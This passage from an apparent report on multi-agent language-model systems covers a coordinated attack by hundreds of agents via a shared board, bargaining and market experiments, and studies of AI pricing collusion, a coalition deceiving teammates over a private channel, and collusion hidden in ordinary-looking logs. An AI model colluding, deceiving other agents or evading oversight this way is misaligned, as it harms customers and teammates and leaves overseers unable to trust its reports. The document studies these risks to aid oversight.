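A shared board makes it much easier for a large group to organise. Connecting 1,200 agents directly to one another would take 719,400 links, whereas a board needs only one link per agent. One post can reach all the other agents, so an agent can share a useful discovery or propose a plan without deciding whom to tell. The board is a hub, as defined earlier, but no orchestrator checks what passes through it.

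Speed made the agents' activity much harder to supervise, though it did not create the board or give them a reason to use it. If a person needed ten seconds to read each message or file, 70,000 of them would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. No reader could have kept up during the three-day attack. Any message, whatever its content, could have triggered an automatic alarm, because agents that are meant to be isolated should not be exchanging messages.

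This case differs from a loop because the agents were making progress, and from a deadlock because they divided the work instead of blocking one another. Tests that only measure task completion would miss it, or might even count the coordination as a success.

### Better models or better structure

Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve. A better model is more likely to notice an ambiguous town name or recognise that a conversation is finished. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every kind of team, with no sign of levelling off in the range they tested. Most of the evidence comes from older models. Cemri and colleagues' traces date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and companies have since released much stronger models than any in the scaling study or the philosophers' test.

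Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not be enough, because many of the failures come from how developers organise the agents. Bisconti and colleagues argue that models which are each safe on their own can still fail together, and warn that supervising agents may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Their paper reports no experiments, so it explains how such failures could arise but not how common they are.

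The dining philosophers problem is a more direct test, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from it that the outcome depends on the protocol rather than the model's ability. One logical argument for this is that identical agents that receive the same information, act at the same moment and always respond to the same situation in the same way must all make the same choice. More intelligent agents would still do so unless they could choose at random or the rules made them different from one another.

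The results are less clear-cut than that conclusion. Under the same rules, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model. The researchers tested the different prompts and extra rounds of messages on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling that model to think about what the others would do cut the deadlock rate to 5%, without any messages or fixed order. A stronger model might do this unprompted. To find out how much structure matters, researchers would have to test all the changes on several newer models.

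Better models could also make some failures worse. Agents that are better at sharing discoveries and dividing work are more useful to their principals, but they also make a group pursuing the wrong goal more effective. In one of Cemri and colleagues' cases, a team of agents wrote a chess program and accepted it after superficial checks, although it did not follow the game's rules. The agents in the July incident, by contrast, organised a joint attack involving hundreds of them.

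Companies can therefore expect better models to reduce misreadings and needless loops, but they should not wait for those models to solve problems that a simple rule can prevent. A fixed order for booking equipment, a limit on messages and an alarm on forbidden channels work however capable the agents are, as long as the agents cannot switch them off.

Who can impose such rules depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. The publisher can set a booking order for its own agents, but it needs its suppliers' agreement to bind their agents too. It cannot impose the order on a stranger's agent on the open internet.

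## Language-model agents that bargain and trade, 2025 to 2026

Some companies already let language-model agents negotiate for them. Walmart uses agents from the software firm Pactum to agree on small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. But most of what researchers know about how such agents behave comes from simulated markets. One exception is the small market in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings and the goods actually changed hands.

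### When the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays for one of them. In the larger version, 100 invented customers look for a Mexican meal or a contractor among 300 invented businesses.

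Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. If any of these is missing, the order is worth nothing to the customer, who still has to pay for it. A complete order is worth twice the average price. If a meal costs $12 on average, a customer who wants outdoor seating and pays $11 gains $13 if the order is complete, but loses $11 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating. An assistant therefore has to ask about the features before it compares prices.

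When the search returned the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Gains were lower with ordinary keyword search, and lower still with longer lists. In the restaurant market, increasing the list from three businesses to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also recorded how often assistants accepted the first, second and third proposals they received. Every model tested preferred the first, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases, and most hardly ever took the third. The researchers put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hired the first contractor to respond 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%), which is below that range. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some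 settings.

Arrival time could matter more than price in this market, whereas on a stock exchange it only decides between orders at the same price. Suppose a supplier of photographs receives 1,000 requests and earns 50 euros on each order. At GPT-4.1's rates, it wins 133 orders if its proposals always arrive third and 600 if they always arrive first, so software fast enough to move it from third to first would add more than 23,000 euros in profit. Cutting its price by 10 euros would lower its profit on every order and bring in few new orders if buyers' agents ignore late proposals.

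But only one supplier can be first, so if all four buy faster software, they end up in the same costly race as the trading firms that Budish and colleagues studied.

The acceptance rates don't show how much cheaper a late proposal would have to be before an agent preferred it. The agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases that waiting helps. A buyer may avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary program collect proposals until a deadline, as in the Contract Net, and show them to the model together. The stronger models chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results, so they seem to handle lists better than proposals that arrive one by one.

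These models date from 2024 and 2025. Studies of newer models have used other kinds of market. An opening offer strongly affected what other agents did in one of these markets but had little effect in another.

### Fast answers and good answers

A seller that wants to respond first can use a smaller language model, which answers sooner but makes more mistakes. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They could also speed up a model by storing these numbers less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Their method uses 4 bits only in the layers where doing so reduces accuracy the least, and 8 bits in the rest.

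One test replayed Nvidia and Amazon share prices from 5 August 2024, second by second. When a profitable gap between buying and selling prices appeared, the agents decided whether to trade, and faster agents got better prices. In the other test, agents played the fighting game *Street Fighter* against one another and received a rating based on wins and losses.

| Test | Model | Time to answer | Result |
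|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% gain in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% gain |
| Trading | 14 billion, 4 bits in a fifth of layers | 713 ms | 26.5% gain |
| Trading | 14 billion, 4 bits in two fifths of layers | 623 ms | 12.9% gain |
| Trading | 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | 12.9% loss |
| Game | 7 billion, mixed | 354 ms | rating 2.33 |
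| Game | 3 billion, mixed | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Game | 1.5 billion, 8 bits | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |

In the game, a mid-sized model did best because the smallest one chose its moves badly and the 7-billion-parameter model reacted too slowly. Answering in less than 200 ms brought no benefit because a character can carry out only about five actions a second. In trading, the largest model won, and adjusting how much it was compressed gave the best balance between speed and quality.

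A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a correct decision earns 10 euros, minus 5 euros for each second of delay, and a wrong one loses 10 euros. A model that is right with probability q and answers after t seconds then earns on average

q(10 − 5t) − 10(1 − q)

A large model that is right 80% of the time and takes 0.8 s earns 2.80 euros per decision. If light compression reduces these figures to 79% and 0.7 s, it earns 3.04 euros. If heavy compression reduces them to 60% and 0.5 s, it earns only 0.50 euros. A small model that is right half the time would break even if it answered instantly, but loses money with any delay.

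The trading results are weak evidence of what such agents could earn in a real market. They come from two shares on a single day, when share prices fell sharply around the world, and from an artificial rule that linked speed to price. The best model took 713 ms, about 100,000 times as long as a typical race between trading firms in London. Language-model agents are more likely to compete on speed where their rivals also run language models, as the businesses in Magentic Marketplace did.

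### What extra rounds cost

Liang and Xu studied bargaining in which neither the seller nor the buyer had an alternative trading partner. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer's customers want either about 80 units or about 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

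The researchers compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side plans as well as it can and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers:

| | Agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gain, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

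In Rubinstein's alternating-offers result, two fully informed sides agree in the first round. Here the buyer's private knowledge can add a round. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals how much it needs, and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, but one with low demand refuses and makes a smaller offer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement therefore takes an average of 1 round when the buyer opens and 1.5 when the seller does.

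The agents reproduced only part of this. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for about 78 units if demand was high and 42 if it was low, which revealed the level of demand to the seller. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed about 60 units on average, which is halfway between those amounts and suited neither kind of buyer.

More capable models found better contracts but took longer. The providers' best models took 3.25 rounds and obtained 98.9% of the possible gain before the penalty for delay, while their weakest took 2.75 rounds and obtained 91.0%. After the penalty, both groups kept about 65%. Individual models differed more. GPT-5.2 kept 76.9% with 2.68 rounds, while Qwen3-Max kept 50.8% with 3.75.

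The effect of delay depends on the discount factors, which the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. At 0.9, two extra rounds reduce a gain by 19%. But agents finish a round in seconds, and no ordinary contract loses a tenth of its value that quickly. Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted figure as a stress test. The figure is more realistic when an employee has to approve every offer, because a round can then take a day.

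Some agents also accepted contracts that lost money, against their instructions. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between the middle ones and none between the best. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. A short program could catch many of these errors, for example by blocking any sale of 50 units for less than the $1,500 they cost the seller to make. Checking a buyer's contract is harder because the program has to estimate how many units the buyer will sell.

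Making the first offer hardly affected how the two sides divided the gain. Buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they didn't. In Magentic Marketplace, an early proposal could end the search before rival proposals were considered, but in a two-party negotiation the other side can make a counteroffer.

Patience mattered more, though less than the theory predicts. The buyer got 40% of the gain when the seller was much more patient, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with a prediction of about 91%. The models apparently tended towards an even split. The agents applied whatever discount factor their instructions gave them, so a company can make its agent bargain as if the company were more patient than it is.

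### First offers among many traders

A double auction is a market in which buyers and sellers both post prices, as on a stock exchange. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in such a market soon trade near the price that balances supply and demand, even if each knows only their own price limit. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*.

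The market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers. The most a buyer could pay ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so did the least a seller could accept. In equilibrium, agents trade six units per round at $2.00 each, for a total gain of $7.50. The software picked agents at random to act, up to 300 times per round, and every new offer had to improve on the best one so far. Each market ran for five rounds.

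The first offer strongly influenced agents on the other side of the market. With GPT-5.4, the side that went first opened at a wide range of prices. In all but one case, the other side then began at its own limit, a price that left it no profit. For example, a seller might open at $3.00, and a buyer who could pay at most $2.50 would immediately offer $2.50 instead of starting at $1.50 and raising its offer if necessary. With GPT-5.4-mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the agent that opened gave up its profit.

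After the opening offers, most agents improved the price by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually held out until the gap had almost closed, so many rounds ended before willing buyers and sellers had traded:

| Agents | Share of the possible gain, by round | Spread of prices around $2.00 in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
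| People (Smith's experiment) | not given | 3.5% |

The comparison with people is approximate because it sets averages over ten simulated markets against a single session from 1962. More turns per round might also have let GPT-5.4 complete more trades. But waiting is risky in any market that closes at a fixed time. A single buyer may get a better price by holding out for another cent, but if all the buyers do this, many of them will fail to buy.

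Struski and colleagues warn against concluding that smaller models trade better, since they did not design the experiment to test model size. The results also don't show whether responding quickly is an advantage, because the software chose at random who acted next, so a faster agent would not have had more turns.

### A market with real goods

In Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models then bargained on Slack for a week in December 2025 without consulting the employees. The employees exchanged goods according to the deals from one run, in which all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

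Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, without carrying out their deals. One again used only Opus. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Comparing the same item across runs gave estimates of what the stronger model was worth:

- As a seller, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku.
- As a buyer, Opus paid $2.45 less.
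- Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each.

The median price was $12, so these differences are noticeable. In the most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested agents bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

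The employees mostly did not notice which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, when ranking them without knowing which model they had in each. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

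A seller who gets $38 for a bike has no reason to suspect that another agent could have got $65. A company could check for such losses by having a second model price a sample of its deals, but most private users would not go to that trouble. The employees might also have paid closer attention if the Haiku deals had cost them real money.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and received money to spend, so strangers or firms might bargain harder. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if customers think the expensive one pays for itself. Liang and Xu's simulations only partly support Anthropic's finding. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, it did better as both buyer and seller. Between models from different companies, capability predicted results poorly. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in the test, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best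 models from OpenAI and Google.

### Investors that withdraw together

Agents that never negotiate can still do harm if they all sell at the same time. Investment funds are vulnerable to this because investors who leave early can shift costs onto those who stay. Suppose 100 investors each have 100 euros in a fund, and selling the fund's assets quickly brings in only 90% of their value. If half the investors withdraw their 100 euros, the fund has to sell assets worth about 5,556 euros to pay them 5,000. The other 50 investors are left with about 89 euros each. Anyone who expects many others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, even if the assets are sound.

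Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti of the European Central Bank simulated such withdrawals in *Ex Machina* (2026) with two kinds of agent. According to a column in Mint, agents that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, tended to stay or leave together, and they sometimes left when the fund's condition gave them no reason to.

Language-model agents reasoned about the fund's prospects and did not panic needlessly. But they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and others stayed, and total withdrawals were hard to predict. The column attributes this to differences in how each model interprets the situation. If most investors relied on the same model, they might disagree less, since copies of one model often made identical choices in the dining philosophers test.

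A partial withdrawal usually does less damage than a full one, but a fund also has to decide how much cash to keep. With Q-learning agents, it faces a few possible outcomes, one of them disastrous. With language-model agents, it may face many outcomes between the two extremes. The four economists conclude that regulators need to know which kinds of AI trading firms use.

### A model of AI wealth advisers

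In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, simulated AI advisers that manage the savings of many clients. The advisers are equations rather than language models. Each forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades. Kohli based the share prices on real returns from 1990 to 2022 and varied the fraction of the market that the advisers managed.

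If most advisers run on a few language models, their views will resemble one another. For N clients whose advisers' views have an average correlation of r, the number of effectively independent views is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With millions of clients, this comes to about 1/r. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in a view comes from the model and the rest from the client's circumstances. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers. Two randomly chosen clients use the same provider with probability 0.66, a figure based on chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation is then

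r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

Millions of clients therefore amount to about two independent investors. Even if every client used a different provider, the number would rise only to 3.5.

The advisers' risk rules made falls in the whole market worse, but their similar views did not. An adviser that changes its view usually sells one share to buy another, so most of the money stays in the market. The risk rules move money out of shares altogether. Half of the simulated advisers cut their clients' shareholdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a client's portfolio had lost 15%. Many advisers apply these rules on the same day, and their selling pushes prices down further, which can trigger the rules for other clients. In the crash of May 2010, another automatic rule, which tied a fund's sales to trading volume, sped up selling in a similar way.

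When such advisers managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed share prices down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they managed 15%, the fall was at least 2.2%. Automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month caused much smaller falls. At a 5% market share, the fast advisers' effect was 1.82 times that of the monthly advisers, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

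Kohli tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Different settings for the risk rules, gradual selling and a circuit breaker based on the advisers' combined trading | 63% smaller |
| A wider choice of model providers | almost none (0.2% larger) |
| Random variation in the advisers' views | larger |

The first row combines three measures. Giving advisers different settings worked best against the volatility rule, because they then react at different volatility levels instead of all at once. Gradual selling worked best against the rule that halves shareholdings after a loss. Neither reduced clients' returns measurably in the simulation.

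Random variation probably failed for the same reason that similar views did little harm. In Kohli's model, each further sale of a share moves its price by less than the one before. When advisers agree, they have already pushed some shares far from their usual prices, so a general wave of selling moves those prices less, whereas it has its full effect on every share when views differ. This explanation depends on the assumed link between sales and prices, and the pattern became much weaker when Kohli made each sale move the price equally.

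In a replay of the 2020 crash, putting a tenth of the market under AI advisers made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. A combination of remedies reduced this added depth to 2.5 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than that. In a replay of the 2008 crash, the advisers did not deepen the fall, because they sold early and bought again before prices reached their lowest point.

Using more providers limits the damage when one model makes a serious mistake. Kohli gave a single provider's advisers falsely pessimistic views for five days. Prices fell by about 1% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.2% if it served 10%. When every provider received the same false information, the number of providers made no difference.

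*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents can move together even if they share no model or information, because they may follow the crowd when their own evidence is weak. Varied models may therefore not be enough to prevent this, and the paper recommends keeping the environments in which agents interact independent of one another. For wealth advisers, this could mean hiding each company's agents' trades from other companies' agents, though all the agents would still see the same share prices.

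## Collusion between language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Language-model agents that set prices for competing sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The Q-learning programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn, whereas the GPT-4 runs lasted 300. If sellers change prices every five minutes, 300 periods take 25 hours.

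In each period, both agents set a price and then saw both prices, their own sales and their own profit. Their instructions gave the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy, but not how sales depend on price or that the rival was also a program. The agents' top priority, according to the instructions, was to maximize the seller's long-run profit. Each agent also wrote down plans and insights, which the software included in that agent's next prompt because the model keeps no memory between calls.

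The researchers compared two versions of the opening paragraph. The profit wording added an instruction not to undermine profitability. The sales wording allowed risky experiments and included a note that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the sales wording charged 1.69 on average, and their profit gain was about 55%, where 0% is competition and 100% is a perfect cartel. Agents with the profit wording charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. Each kind of agent answered "yes" 20 times out of 20 when asked whether lower prices bring more sales, so the wording apparently changed what they focused on.

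The wording of instructions also affected profits in a simulated auction with two bidders who valued an item equally. Competition should push their bids up to the full value and leave them no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while agents told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

The agents reacted only mildly to each other's prices. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower with the profit wording and 0.2 cents lower with the sales wording. Calvano and colleagues' programs had punished price cuts much more harshly.

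### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The model charged an average price of 1.79, still above the competitive price, and its profit gain was about 43%, smaller than GPT-4's.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the market to four sellers and ran it for 200 periods with the cheapest current model from each of four providers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. When all four sellers used the same model, the results over 20 runs were:

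| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

Claude and Gemini did better for the sellers than Q-learning, which had reached 56% with four sellers. GPT's figure was negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. The high prices hurt customers and sellers alike.

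These agents may not have been colluding in the economists' sense, which requires sellers to punish undercutting. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell and usually stopped moving within about 30 periods. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. In four of the all-Gemini runs, however, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers pay too much in either case, but inertia seems to explain these prices better than fear of punishment does.

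A seller can exploit such inertia by undercutting its rivals. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly price, its profit per period rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents did this on a smaller scale. They charged 1.79 on average and earned more than the Gemini agents, which kept the price up by charging 1.85.

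Other experiments produced different forms of collusion. Lee describes work by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two sellers of two products divided the market, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which agents used messages to collude explicitly rather than tacitly.

### A coalition inside a team

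Agents can also collude when they are supposed to work toward a common goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings: transferring hospital patients, assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings. The agents discuss the task, and then each chooses an action. Because the scoring rules are explicit, a program can compare the team's result with the best possible one.

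Let F be the team's total score, x* the best combination of choices and x the combination that results when some agents form a coalition. The coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices cost the team at least Δ points:

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

A second measure, the coalition advantage, shows who bears the loss. It is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs.

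Suppose four of the map publisher's agents process photographs on either a fast computer or a slow one. An agent on the slow computer scores 3 points. On the fast one, each agent scores 10 points if one or two agents use it, 8 if three do and 7 if all four do. The best total is 28, with everyone on the fast computer. But agents A and B agree on a private channel to tell C and D that the fast computer is broken:

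| Agent | Choice | Score | Score after switching | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| B | fast | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| C | slow | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | slow | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The total is 26, so the team loses 2 points, and the coalition advantage is 5 − 0 = 5. An overseer who looked only at the total might miss such a small loss. But the figures would be the same if C and D had chosen the slow computer by mistake, so Nakamura and colleagues compared their results with runs where the agents had no private channel.

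They tested 19 models, giving two agents a private channel. In some runs, the two agents had only their ordinary cooperative instructions. In others, their instructions told them to maximize their own combined score. A language model also rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Change compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the coalition |
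|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 models | 15 models |
| Rating of messages rose by at least 1 point | 2 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, even when not told to. The rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and at least 11 would do so about a third of the time. The channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to communicate, which could have helped them even if they did not intend to harm the others.

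The agents' messages did not always match their actions. Models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger coalition advantage, even when instructed to favour the coalition. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them. In the software setting, for example, colluders who claimed authority or offered favours sometimes all chose the same task, which left them worse off than if they had not tried to persuade anyone. In the hospital setting, coalitions usually succeeded if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, whereas agents from ordinary departments had fewer ways to influence the result.

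### Speculators and trend followers

In financial markets, agents that coordinate can profit at the expense of other investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) modelled speculators that have private information and trade through learning programs. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) attributes this to two mechanisms. Programs can learn to retaliate when the price suggests that another speculator has traded too aggressively. In very noisy markets, they can instead discard aggressive strategies too early, which he calls "artificial stupidity".

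Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented newer research on speculators that exploit trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The abstract on Luohan Academy's page for *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a model with trend followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means. The speculators' programs plan ahead, accounting for how a trade today changes their later opportunities.

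Suppose a share is worth $100 and the speculators know it. They buy together at an average of $102, and the rising price attracts trend followers, who push it to $110. The speculators then sell at an average of $107 and make $5 a share. When the price returns to $100, the trend followers take the loss. The arbitrageurs could prevent the bubble by selling early, but they don't have enough money to hold out against everyone who is buying.

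The speculators have to coordinate because one alone may be too small to start the trend. Each also has an incentive to sell before the others, which could end the rise too soon.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational human speculators can amplify trend followers' trades, and derives a similar result for learning agents. The Wharton research adds that programs can learn to coordinate both the buying and the selling. This result comes from a model rather than real trading. It is also weak evidence of how language-model agents would behave, because Goldstein's slides describe the method as "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning".

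### What speed adds

The pricing experiments counted periods but did not vary how long a period lasts. At Lee's pace of 30 periods, a market would settle in a month if sellers changed prices daily, in two and a half hours if they changed them every five minutes, and in one minute if they changed them every two seconds. Agents that reprice faster could therefore reach a high price sooner, although these experiments did not test whether agents would behave the same way at every speed.

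Faster repricing also lets sellers punish undercutting sooner, which in theory makes a high price easier to sustain. But the agents in Lee's markets rarely punished anyone. Less patient sellers should have more reason to undercut, yet Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones left the average price at 1.69. The agents' plans even mentioned price wars more often. The test was loose because the instruction did not say how much less a later profit was worth, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the theory describes language-model agents well.

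Speed can make collusion both harder and easier for a regulator to detect. A regulator that checks prices once a week would see only the settled price in a fast market, not how the sellers reached it or how they reacted to a price cut. A bubble could begin and end between two checks. However, a seller that changes its price every five minutes sets 2,016 prices a week, compared with seven for one that changes it daily. A regulator that obtained all of these prices would have far more data to search for patterns, though it might still act too late to prevent the harm.

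The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls tacit collusion between trading agents a plausible risk and treats coordination under tight time limits as an open research question.

### What an overseer can check

An agent's written notes are easy to read but can be misleading. Lee counted how often each model's plans and insights mentioned collusion, across all the markets in which it took part:

| Model | Periods with a mention of collusion | Profit gain when all sellers used it |
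|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini | 23% | 72% |
| Claude | 21% | 79% |
| GPT | 0.1% | −15% |

An overseer who searched for the word would suspect DeepSeek most, although its prices were the lowest of the four. Asking the model is no more reliable. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, but in their experiment, agents running GPT-4 kept prices high. Agents can also hide coordination in messages that look ordinary, so a harmless-looking log does not prove that they acted independently.

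Prices and bids show what the agents did, but an overseer needs to know costs and demand to tell whether a price is too high. Profits alone can also mislead. In the GPT markets, for example, low profits came from prices above the monopoly level. In an auction, a low bid might result from collusion or from a low valuation.

Finding coordinated speculation requires looking at the order of price changes. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* gives the variance-ratio test as an example of the kind of statistic a regulator needs. For two days, the ratio is

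variance of two-day price changes / (2 × variance of one-day price changes)

If changes on successive days are uncorrelated, the ratio is 1. If their correlation is 0.3, the ratio is 1.3, which indicates a trend. A bubble that builds over several days and then collapses could give a ratio above 1 over short intervals and below 1 over longer ones. But ordinary trend following can produce similar figures without coordination, so a regulator can use the test to decide where to look but not to identify who is responsible.

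Tests that change one agent's situation give the best evidence of cause. Fish and colleagues reset their market to an early period, erased one agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that the written plans influenced the agents' behaviour. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut and Nakamura and colleagues' private channel are tests of the same kind.

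An overseer can run such tests only if it has access to the agents and can repeat the same situation. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that testing one company's agent by itself is not enough, because learning programs adapt to one another. A competition authority would need working copies of several companies' agents. It can't obtain these just by watching a market, but prices can help it decide which companies to ask for them.

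### How far the laboratory results carry

The simulated markets may make collusion unusually easy, because they have two or four sellers, no new competitors and demand that follows a fixed formula. Fish and colleagues found similar prices when they added random changes in demand, but these changes moved the competitive and monopoly prices by no more than 0.1%. The agents also kept prices high when one seller's product was better than the other's. Both tests are much simpler than a market in which costs, competitors and customers' tastes all change at once.

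Another objection is that sellers in real markets use different models, but Lee's results for mixed markets only partly support it. Across all the mixed markets, the average profit gain was 31%, compared with 40% when all sellers used the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the average gain was only 2% and half of the 20 runs ended near the competitive level, though three ended near the monopoly profit. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found similar levels of collusion in pairs of sellers whether or not the two used the same provider. The map publisher would therefore face less risk of collusion if its four suppliers used four different models than if they all used Claude, but variety alone would not guarantee competitive prices.

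Agents can also keep prices high because they stop looking for better ones. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who found that Q-learning can look collusive because the programs have explored too little. The all-Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00 fit this explanation. A company would probably step in if it noticed it was losing money at such a price, but it would have little reason to correct a price that earned it a monopoly profit.

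The choice of models also limits the results. Lee used the cheapest models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and expects their ranking to change as providers release new ones. Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, and it still kept prices above the competitive level, so stronger reasoning does not necessarily prevent this.

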